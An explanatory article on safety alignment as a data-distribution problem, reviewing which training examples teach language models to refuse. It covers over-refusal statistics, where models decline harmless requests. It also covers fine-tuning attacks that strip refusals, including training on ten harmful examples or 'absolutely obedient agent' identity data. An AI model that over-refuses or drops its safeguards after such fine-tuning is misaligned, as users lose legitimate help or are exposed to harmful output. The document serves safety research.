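# Safety alignment of language models as a data-distribution problem: which examples carry refusal and how it is preserved

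## What does it mean to treat safety alignment as learning from a dataset?

Safety alignment is the part of a language model's training that leads it to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Developers do much of this training with examples. They collect prompts, pair each with a suitable response, and train the model until it responds in the same way to new prompts. If someone later trains the model on other material, such as maths problems or customer-service transcripts, it often refuses fewer harmful requests, even when the new material contains nothing harmful.

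Some researchers treat safety alignment as a data problem. They view the safety examples as a sample from a distribution with distinct parts, and study how well a model learns each part during training and retains it afterwards.

### The stages of training, and one safety example

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer then supplies prompts with example responses and raises the probability of every token in those responses. Preference training comes next. It often uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the accepted one relative to the rejected one. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check. After release, a customer or another developer may fine-tune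 the model again on their own data.

Few developers publish the data they use for this training. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its open models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources dataset by dataset. SFT for the Instruct version, which answers without first writing out its reasoning, used 2,152,112 prompts, of which 110,295 (5.1%) came from three safety datasets. In DPO, the same three supplied 26,671 of 259,922 prompts (10.3%). One of the three comes from *WildGuard* (2024), whose training set of 86,759 items mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones, and direct requests with adversarial ones that try to get around a model's safeguards. So safety data probably includes many examples that teach a model when to answer.

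Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give a mild example of a harmful prompt: a request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Training pairs a prompt like this with a refusal, typically an apology and a statement that the model cannot help, sometimes with a reason. (The two parts may have different effects. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates them and finds that the refusal statement itself contributes significantly to refusals of harmless requests.)

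Xue and colleagues also write a harmless version of the prompt, which asks how to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. The two prompts share most of their words. A model can't learn from the harmful prompt alone whether the theft or the filing cabinet calls for refusal, so it has to learn this from other examples in the dataset. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, adds one-sentence harmless requests for this reason. Without them, almost every short task request in its safety data would come with a refusal.

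### Loss, gradient and the trouble with averages

Training needs a number that measures how far the model is from the desired response. For a prompt x and target response y, the usual choice in SFT is the negative log-likelihood:

ℓ(θ; x, y) = −log p(y | x; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives the target refusal a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each measuring how a small change in that weight would change the loss. Each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

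Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the standard way to combine many examples. It looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over all n of them:

θ̂ = argmin (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Every example counts equally, which sounds fair until the examples fall into groups of different sizes. Write the data distribution P as a mixture of groups:

P = Σ w_g P_g

P_g is the distribution of examples within group g, and w_g is that group's share of the data. The average loss is Σ w_g L_g, where L_g is the average loss within group g, and the gradient is a weighted sum of the group gradients with the same weights. A group might be a category of harm, a language, or a style of request. The analyst chooses the groups, and a poor choice can hide a group the model handles poorly inside a larger one.

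Suppose that 90% of harmful prompts belong to a group on which the model fails 2% of the time, and the other 10% to a group on which it fails 40% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. A developer might accept that overall rate but would not knowingly accept 40% on one group. The average also gives the developer little reason to fix the weaker group first, because eliminating every failure in the large group lowers the overall rate by 1.8 percentage points, the same as cutting the small group's rate from 40% to 22%.

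In the classic demonstration from image recognition, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird against a land background. With empirical risk minimization (ERM), the network reached 97.3% test accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. It had classified every training picture correctly, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

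Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, apply this idea to refusal. In their experiments, later fine-tuning undoes a minority of safety examples much more easily than the rest, even though the model learned them during alignment. They attribute this to empirical risk minimization (ERM), under which gradients from the larger group dominate. They replace it with group distributionally robust optimization, which concentrates training on whichever group is doing worst.

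Developers can also set the shares by hand. Xue and colleagues write the alignment loss as α times the loss on harmful prompts with refusals, plus (1 − α) times the loss on harmless prompts with helpful answers. They tested this on a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. Before training, it refused 3.63% of the harmless counterparts of harmful prompts. After SFT with α = 1, which leaves harmless prompts out of the loss, it refused all of these counterparts. Lowering α to 0.2 helped, but far from enough, since the model still refused 71.37%.

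### How researchers measure refusal

The common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. Researchers usually use another model, the judge, to determine which answers count as harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote 330 harmful prompts, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5. Later papers reuse the prompts under the name HEx-PHI. Ettinger and colleagues use the WildGuard classifier for many of their tests and report 1 − ASR as refusal accuracy. Xue and colleagues search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and count any answer without one as a successful attack.

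These choices make ASR figures from different papers hard to compare. A keyword search counts a garbled answer as a success for the attacker, while GPT-4 is unlikely to give it the top score for harm. The model's competence also affects the result. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned for more epochs (full passes through the data), harmfulness did not keep rising, probably because the overfitted models had become worse at answering questions in general.

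A bigger problem is that a model which refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Xue and colleagues came close to this when they trained the same Llama 3 8B variant on harmful prompts with refusals, together with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. ASR on HEx-PHI fell from 84.55% to 0%, but the model also refused 95.75% of the school-level maths problems in GSM8K. Refusing harmless requests like these is called over-refusal. When they replaced Alpaca with 248 harmless twins of the harmful prompts, refusals on GSM8K dropped to 0.99% and ASR rose to 2.12%. Milder over-refusal can also appear during training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused normal prompts with a probability of about 10% in the early and middle phases of safety training.

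ASR without over-refusal can mislead in the other direction as well, by making a useful correction look like damage. On the WildJailbreak test, which contains both harmful and harmless adversarial prompts, Ettinger and colleagues followed their 7-billion-parameter Instruct model through its later training stages:

| Stage of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
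|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 80.9% | 88.1% |
| After DPO | 72.5% | 96.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 98.0% |

Much of the change during later training looks like a general shift towards answering. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 19.1% to 30.9%, which alone would suggest that the training had eroded safety, but over-refusal fell from 11.9% to 2.0%. The mean of the two rates, each subtracted from 100%, fell only slightly, from 84.5% to 83.6%.

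One over-refusal test may not be enough either. In the same report, K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from another open project, refused 99.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. Yet it scored 87.9% on XSTest, the best-known test of over-refusal. XSTest combines 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones with 200 harmful prompts. A single accuracy figure averages over both kinds of prompt, so it can hide poor performance on one of them.

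### The finding that prompted the field, and the three roles of data

Qi and colleagues tested what happens when customers fine-tune a model that already refuses harmful requests. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for five epochs on 10 harmful requests with harmful answers, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. The model's harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Five gradient steps on the same 10 examples raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%.

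Screening the data for harmful content would not have solved the problem. Ten examples with no toxic content, which taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent", took it from 0% to 87.3% after ten epochs. Most awkward of all was the result for customers with no bad intentions. One epoch on Alpaca raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. (GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rate differs between experiments because the system prompts, the standing instructions given to the model, differed.)

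Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and its ASR on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Harsher training settings may account for part of the larger jump. The 2026 study used five epochs, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 20, whereas Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 for one epoch at 2 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 128. Qi and colleagues also found that high learning rates and small batches generally do more damage.

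Training data can play three roles. Some examples teach refusal in the first place, as the filing-cabinet prompt does when SFT pairs it with a refusal.

Later fine-tuning examples weaken refusal, some more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three epochs on 3,000 examples from Dolly, another harmless instruction dataset. ASR on AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, started at 3.2%. It rose to 9.8% with randomly chosen examples, to 15.1% with those that had the largest gradients, and only to 4.9% with those that had medium-sized gradients.

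The remaining role of safety examples is preservation. A customer or a fine-tuning service adds them to the new data so that the model keeps refusing. Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into Alpaca, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 19.7%, compared with 31.8% without them and 5.5% before fine-tuning. Using 1,000 examples brought no further gain (22.1%). Adding safety examples can work much less well when the new data includes harmful examples. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) added 500 safe examples to a news-classification dataset, 10% of it harmful, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on it. Attacks still succeeded between 15.65% and 84.5% of the time on three tests, compared with 1% to 2.56% for the paper's own method, which constrains how fine-tuning can change the tokens that matter most for safety.

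The same example can serve different purposes. Xue and colleagues use Alpaca as the harmless half of an alignment dataset, where it is supposed to keep the model helpful, while Qi and colleagues use it as the later training data that weakens refusal. A refusal example can likewise be used to train refusal in one stage and to preserve it in another. Evidence that a kind of example works well for one of these purposes is therefore weak evidence about the others.

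### Accounts that start from weights and activations

Other research looks for safety inside the model, either in its weights or in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. In one account, the aligned model is in a "safety basin", a region of weight settings within which it stays safe, and fine-tuning moves it out of that region. *RefusalGuard* (2026) locates refusal in the geometry of the activations and trains the model to keep that geometry stable. The paper argues that defences that act on outputs, prompts or training data generally do not describe the internal structure that produces refusal.

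Guo and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that the loss of safety during fine-tuning depends on more than the data. They ranked Alpaca examples by how strongly their gradients conflict with safety, using two published methods, and fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the 100 least conflicting. ASR still ended above 52% every time, usually lower than with random examples but higher in one of the six comparisons. They also kept the data the same and changed how the weights could move. With LoRA, which fixes the original weights and learns a small low-rank change to them, fine-tuning the original Instruct model on 100 Alpaca examples left ASR at 2.4%, compared with 75.4% after full fine-tuning. The examples alone cannot explain that difference. Guo and colleagues trace the safety failure to the model's last layers.

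The data view better explains which requests fail. Qi and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning hurt safety in some categories more than others, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among the weakest in both models. An uneven supply of safety examples would explain that pattern, while a general account of weights leaving a safe region gives no particular reason for it. However, Qi and colleagues also allow that the imbalance may go back to pretraining. Data are also what people can most easily change, since customers of commercial fine-tuning services choose what to upload but usually cannot edit the weights directly.

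Both approaches depend on the gradient, because an example changes a model only through the gradient it produces. That gradient depends as much on the model's current weights as on the text. When Bach and colleagues call an example high-gradient, they mean that it produces a large gradient in the model they are about to train, so a list of risky examples made for one model may need redoing for the next.

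## Which training examples teach a model to refuse?

To find out whether an example taught a model to refuse, a developer could remove it, retrain the model and count the refusals. Doing this for each of two million examples would take two million training runs. Training data attribution replaces most of those runs with estimates. Each method scores every training example's contribution to a chosen behaviour, and researchers can then remove the highest-scoring examples together and retrain.

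### Four ways to score an example

Influence functions come from statistics and date from the 1970s. They estimate what would happen if one training example z counted slightly more than the others. Add a small extra weight ε to its loss, and the best weights for the model become

θ(ε) = argmin [(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ) + ε ℓ(θ; z)]

As ε grows from zero, these weights move at the rate −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the example's loss. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. To connect the movement to refusal, researchers choose test prompts with refusals as the target responses and compute the gradient of the loss on them, ∇L_test. The influence score multiplies the three parts:

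score(z) = ∇L_testᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

A positive score predicts that giving z more weight would make the refusals likelier, and that removing z would make them less likely. (Some papers use the opposite sign.)

The Hessian can change the ranking. If a model has only two weights, the average loss might curve much more sharply along the first (10) than along the second (0.5). Suppose the test gradient is (1, 1), example A's gradient is (2, 0) and example B's is (0, 1). Multiplying the gradients directly gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Including the inverse Hessian in the product gives A 0.2 and B 2. A's score falls because its gradient acts on a weight that the rest of the data hold nearly fixed.

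For a model with 7 billion weights, the full Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it, most often with EK-FAC, which replaces it with much smaller matrices for each layer. Another method needs less compute because it leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the test gradient and the training gradient, usually after scaling both to the same length. It still requires a gradient for every training example.

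A probe avoids most of that work. Researchers collect responses that show a behaviour and responses that don't, and find a direction v in the model's activations that separates the two. A training example scores highly if its activations lie far along v.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) show in *Concept Influence* that this simple probe roughly approximates an influence function. Their own method, also called Concept Influence, keeps the Hessian but replaces the test gradient with the gradient of the activation along v. It therefore measures an example's effect on a general trait, whereas a standard influence function depends on the exact wording of the test response. Treating the Hessian as the identity matrix and ignoring how each prompt's activations depend on the weights reduces this method to the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, measured along v. The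 difference between the activations for the training response and those for the model's own response approximates that gradient. Dropping the model's own response leaves the simple probe.

These shortcuts are much faster. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions and 1,170 with Concept Influence, excluding the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The activation difference took 142 seconds and the simple probe 57. However, the simple probe doesn't compare an example with what the model would have written anyway, so it can give a high score to an example that would teach the model little.

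The remaining method needs no access to the model. A developer asks another language model, the judge, to read each training example and rate how strongly it would encourage the behaviour. The computation required grows with the length of the dataset, and the developer must repeat it for each new behaviour.

All four scores are predictions that researchers can check only by removing the examples and retraining the model. A method can be better at recognising suspicious examples without being better at predicting their effect. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model on an even mix of good and bad advice. The WildGuard classifier separated the two almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while EK-FAC scored 0.9171. Yet removing examples by their EK-FAC scores changed the model's behaviour at least as much as removing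 them by their WildGuard scores. A retraining test also needs a control in which researchers remove the same number of examples at random, because a smaller dataset can weaken a behaviour whichever examples are missing.

### Refusal was the exception in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee, with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, ran this test on seven behaviours in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (Alignment Forum, 2026). They started with OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a late part of pretraining that focuses on maths, code, reasoning and instruction-following. They trained a rank-64 LoRA on about 25,000 SFT examples, a 1% sample of the data for the version of OLMo 3 that writes out its reasoning.

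The researchers studied refusing a harmful request and redirecting the user, along with six other behaviours: bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, probes, activation differences and a judge (Gemini 3 Flash), removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

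For most behaviours, removing the top 10% had no more effect than removing 10% at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained the word "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet the retrained models told users their feelings were valid as often as before. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. One probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that training run had apparently failed to turn the model into an assistant.

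Filtering did reduce refusal, and probes and the judge were the most effective ways to choose which examples to remove. Training on coding problems alone did not increase refusal at all, although every other behaviour appeared to some degree, with bold formatting and validating feelings weaker. When the researchers added back the 25% of examples that the probe or judge had ranked highest for refusal, refusal returned to a higher level than in the model trained on the full sample without its top 10%.

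Because the scoring methods had failed on other behaviours, the researchers checked whether they worked at all by testing them on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad answers in a narrow area makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

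| Method of choosing what to remove | Risky finance examples removed | Ordinary examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation difference | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| True source labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

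The probe and the judge clearly work here. EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment, presumably because it missed the examples that contributed most to it. The test is easy, though, because half the examples were risky, and those came from a different source and covered a different subject.

Rosser and Lee explain their results by distinguishing behaviours that SFT teaches from those it only elicits. Mid-training already includes a lot of assistant-like text, some of it from Tulu 3, an earlier instruction dataset from which the developers drew much of the SFT data. The model may have learned a whole assistant persona during mid-training, including the use of bold text and balanced opinions. Almost any chat data could then bring out that persona, and no particular examples would be responsible for individual parts of it.

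Two experiments support this. The researchers made the mid-trained model start its reasoning with "Okay", which is common in its training data. Most behaviours moved towards the levels seen after SFT, but refusal did not increase. They also cut off the finished model's responses just before a behaviour appeared and let the mid-trained model continue. It usually produced the behaviour, except when the behaviour was refusing or validating feelings.

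Validating feelings does not fit the theory well. SFT seems to teach it, as it does refusal, yet filtering did not remove it. The examples that teach a behaviour can evidently be too widely spread, or too unexpected in form, for these methods to find. This makes the result for refusal more informative, because it suggests that SFT teaches refusal through examples that are easy to recognise.

### Preference pairs that reward compliance

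Examples that teach refusal may have to compete with others that teach compliance. OLMo 2 7B shows this in its DPO stage, which used about 378,000 pairs of responses. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire, studies harmful requests followed by a formatting instruction. One request asks for a message spreading false information about a competitor, in no more than 50 words. The SFT model complied in 0% of 100 attempts and the DPO model in 95%. Without the word limit, both models refused every time.

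To build a probe, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 requests of this form that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. For each request, they subtracted the SFT model's activations on the refusal from its activations on the harmful answer, then averaged these differences across all the requests. They computed a similar difference for every DPO pair, subtracting the activations on the rejected response from those on the accepted one, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the probe's direction.

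The pairs at the top had an accepted response that complied with a harmful or explicit request and a rejected response that refused, while the pairs at the bottom had the opposite preference. The way the Allen Institute built the dataset helps to explain the pairs at the top. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers, and the best became the accepted response. The rejected response was a random choice from the rest. A fluent answer that followed the instructions could therefore beat a refusal.

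Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated DPO, measuring harmful answers to 120 real user prompts of the same form:

- Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the harmful behaviour by 63%.
- Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs cut it by 78%, with a small loss on maths problems.
- Removing every pair that included a response from any of four source models cut it by 84%.

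The last figure came from a much less selective removal, although it looks like the best result. If all 20 models had contributed equally, removing four would have eliminated about 37% of the pairs. The four ranking methods that Xiao and Aranguri tried for this experiment also picked different sets of models, so the result does not identify four models as clearly responsible. Swapping labels is a different test from removal because it adds thousands of examples that teach refusal as well as removing examples that teach compliance.

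With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe beat both a GPT-5-mini judge and a gradient method, although the other two did better when the fewest pairs were removed. Ranking the full dataset took about 12 GPU-hours ($30) with the probe and 128 ($320) with gradients, while the judge cost $500. These figures exclude the work of finding the 150 requests, which the probe and the gradient method needed but the judge did not. That work started with sampling 100 responses from each model to each of 8,000 candidate requests, with and without the formatting instruction, which produced about 3.2 million responses for GPT-5-mini to score.

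OLMo 3's preference data have a similar problem. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that distinguish accepted from rejected responses, and found that DPO on this dataset made models less robust to jailbreaks than they were after SFT. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), which presents the same research, reports that many of the responsible pairs present a harmful request as fiction, and that the accepted response complies while the rejected one refuses. A model trained with DPO on the original data helped with a supposed thriller scene about converting a Glock handgun to fully automatic fire, but refused when the corrected data were used instead.

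*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) measured the values that OLMo 3 7B Instruct expresses at each stage of training. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO, mostly because the model became less likely to refuse.

Not all of these pairs are mistakes, since some probably helped DPO reduce OLMo 3's over-refusal. Xiao and Aranguri's removals and swaps both increased over-refusal slightly, so a developer who deletes such pairs in bulk should expect some of it to return. OLMo 2's data also contain the opposite error. In one pair at the bottom of the ranking, the accepted response declines to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

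### What a single refusal teaches

Removing thousands of examples at once doesn't show what each one contributes. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) try to describe the effect of a single example in terms a person can read. They use Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's activations into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects.

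They keep 75 features that differ between harmful and harmless prompts and record how active each one is on several thousand test prompts. These values form a matrix X. A second list, Y, contains the log-probability that the model answers each prompt with "I can't". A ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large coefficients, then predicts Y from X:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

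Each coefficient in W describes how one feature relates to refusal. The method estimates how one gradient step on a single training pair changes W. It separates the change caused by the model representing the test prompts differently (X) from the change caused by a shift in its tendency to refuse (Y).

They applied it to 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 helpful answers to harmless ones, and found that the effects often spread to other kinds of request. Training the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, as one would hope. But it also strengthened the link between refusal and requests that characterise religious and ethnic groups, and weakened the link between refusal and questions about copyright permission. A refusal of a question about penis size mainly affected a feature for ordinary, harmless enquiries,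 so an example like that could teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

The regression is a crude model of refusal. On the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted whether the language model would refuse with 69.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.0%. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, it beat the baseline by a wider margin, with 63.9% against 50%. It cannot capture any influence that does not pass through the 75 features.

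Habibi and colleagues also removed the pairs that seemed to teach the wrong lesson and fine-tuned the model again. In the most successful version, people reviewed the flagged pairs before removal, and accuracy on 200 test prompts was 84.0%, compared with 79.5% after training on all 200 pairs. The difference is nine prompts in one training run, and there was no control that removed pairs at random. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 85.0% but refused only 74% of the harmful prompts, compared with 96% for the filtered model. I would be cautious about using the method to clean a dataset, but the spillover the paper describes is a plausible reason why refusal training so often produces over-refusal.

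Concept Influence uses one direction for a whole trait. Kowal and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B by using it to remove data that caused emergent misalignment, and it outperformed standard influence functions on all their datasets. The simple probe was often competitive, but it sometimes failed completely when the bad data looked nothing like the test questions, as with maths solutions that contained mistakes.

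On ordinary data, the probe did best. Kowal and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations of which roughly 2–3% are toxic. The model's score for following instructions rose from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the probe ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The researchers did not measure refusal, so this is indirect evidence about which examples teach it.

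### Do influence scores beat random selection?

EK-FAC's weak result in the finance experiment has precedents. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) hid 20 harmful examples among harmless ones, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA, and checked whether the top-ranked example for a harmful answer was itself harmful. With equal numbers of both kinds, three gradient-based methods were right at least 92.5% of the time. When harmful examples made up 8% of the data, the best of the three was right 7.3% of the time. A method that compares the model's internal representations of the texts, which is closer to what a probe does, was right 97.7% of the time.

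Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the Hessian and the difficulty of knowing whether fine-tuning has converged. They also point to a more basic problem, which is that a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour. However, a method scores well in their test by finding examples that resemble the harmful answer, which favours methods that compare representations. They did not retrain the model without the harmful examples to see which method had found the most influential ones.

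Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did retrain. They argue that earlier studies confused the choice of examples with the choice of what to do to them. Most of their experiments concern questions that no one can answer, but they repeated them for safety refusal on OLMo 2 7B. They used EK-FAC to choose the examples that should help refusal most, by default 2.5% of the SFT data, and then deleted them, doubled their weight, or replaced their responses while keeping the prompts. Higher scores are better in this selection of their results:

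| Change to the SFT data | Examples chosen by | WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Delete | Influence | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Delete | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Double the weight | Influence | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Double the weight | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.524 |
| Rewrite to refuse | Influence | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
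| Rewrite to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite to comply | Influence | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly helped refusal hurt it less than deleting random ones, and giving them more weight did not help. Rewriting their responses as refusals raised the WildJailbreak score by nearly nine points, while doing the same to random examples had almost no effect.

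This makes influence scores useful for a different purpose. Rewriting an example changes what it teaches, so the effect of the new version is weak evidence of what the original taught. The scores may simply have found prompts on sensitive subjects, where a new refusal would be relevant, whereas a refusal attached to a random coding question teaches little about harm. When the new responses complied, selecting examples at random also did nearly as much damage on WildJailbreak as selecting them by influence, though not on HarmBench.

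Luo and colleagues say over-refusal caused the XSTest score to fall after rewriting. That is likely true when the examples were rewritten to refuse. But rewriting the same examples to comply lowered the score to the same value, so other failures clearly lower it too.

The best evidence for influence scores comes from Paulo and colleagues, who fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to general test questions were misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence reduced this to about 40%, removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% barely changed it. They repeated each experiment 12 times with different starting values and data orders, so chance is an unlikely explanation. EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient similarity.

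Their scoring method may partly explain why their results differ from those of other studies. For each test question, they compared several answers, some more misaligned than others, and weighted the gradients by how far each answer differed from the average. Whatever the answers shared, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancelled out. Their data were also all of one kind, so their task was very different from searching for refusal in a general SFT dataset.

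Paulo and colleagues found that the rankings also depended on the model. Scores from one model helped somewhat to filter another's data, but they worked best for the model that produced them. A published list of the most important safety examples would therefore be of limited use to anyone training a different model.

### How concentrated is the teaching of refusal?

Models seem to learn refusal mainly from a recognisable part of the data, which makes up a few per cent of an SFT dataset. There is much less evidence that a small number of examples within that part account for most of the effect. If safety data made up about 5% of Rosser and Lee's sample, as in the SFT data for OLMo 3 Instruct, a 10% cut chosen by a good judge or probe could remove nearly all of it. Their result would then show that a model doesn't learn to refuse without safety data, but it wouldn't show that some safety examples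 matter more than others.

Luo and colleagues' deletion experiment fits this reading. Removing 2.5% of the data, chosen for its estimated contribution to refusal, had hardly any effect. Either the EK-FAC estimates were poor, or the remaining examples taught the same thing, or both. Comparing this result with the removal of an equal share chosen by a probe or a judge would help distinguish these explanations.

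Small LoRA runs can show which kind of data teaches refusal, because they take little enough compute to repeat many times with different parts of the data left out. Their results may not carry over to full training. Rosser and Lee's model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA can also change how much a given dataset affects refusal.

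The effect of filtering also depends on the size of the dataset. If safety examples make up 5% of the data, there would be about 1,250 in the sample of 25,000 and about 125,000 in the full dataset. In the finance experiment, the judge caught 97.3% of the bad examples. At that rate, filtering would leave about 34 safety examples in the sample and 3,400 in the full dataset. If a few hundred are enough to teach refusal, the same filter could remove the behaviour from a model trained on the sample but leave it intact in one trained on the full dataset.

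## How many safety examples are needed, and of what kind?

A few hundred examples can be enough. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three models that had no safety training: LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B. They trained each model with LoRA for four epochs on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The prompts in the safety examples came from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safe responses, most of which were refusals. When safety examples made up about 3% of the data, the models became much safer, with no significant loss on standard benchmarks.

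With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds. Newer models have the same problem. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* repeats this training with 1,000 refusals and 20,000 Alpaca examples. Llama 3 8B then responded safely to 93% of harmful prompts but refused 21% of the harmless ones in XSTest and 41% of those in OR-Bench, a larger set of harmless prompts built around toxic words. Qwen2.5-7B responded safely to 95% of harmful prompts but refused 66% of the OR-Bench prompts.

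### Choosing examples by subject and response

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether a better choice of examples could reduce the number needed. They drew on the 2,483 safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues had released, which turned out to be quite mixed. The WildGuard classifier sorted them into four types:

| Request | Response | Example of a request |
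|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | Outline how to steal from Starbucks |
| Harmful | Gives a safe answer | Research religions whose customs others find intolerable |
| Harmless | Refuses | Research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky |
| Harmless | Answers | Demonstrate how to cook something |

The classifier's labels are debatable, since the question about religions hardly seems harmful. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA for three epochs on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 examples of a single type, and repeated this with ten random draws. Adding refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful output the most, without making the model less helpful on ordinary instructions.

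They then compared several ways of selecting sets of 50 to 1,000 examples. One takes equal numbers from each category of harm, using labels from a language model. Another takes the examples closest to the average embedding of their category (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning). The last finds examples similar to labelled ones in another dataset. Each method also has a version that selects only refusals of harmful requests.

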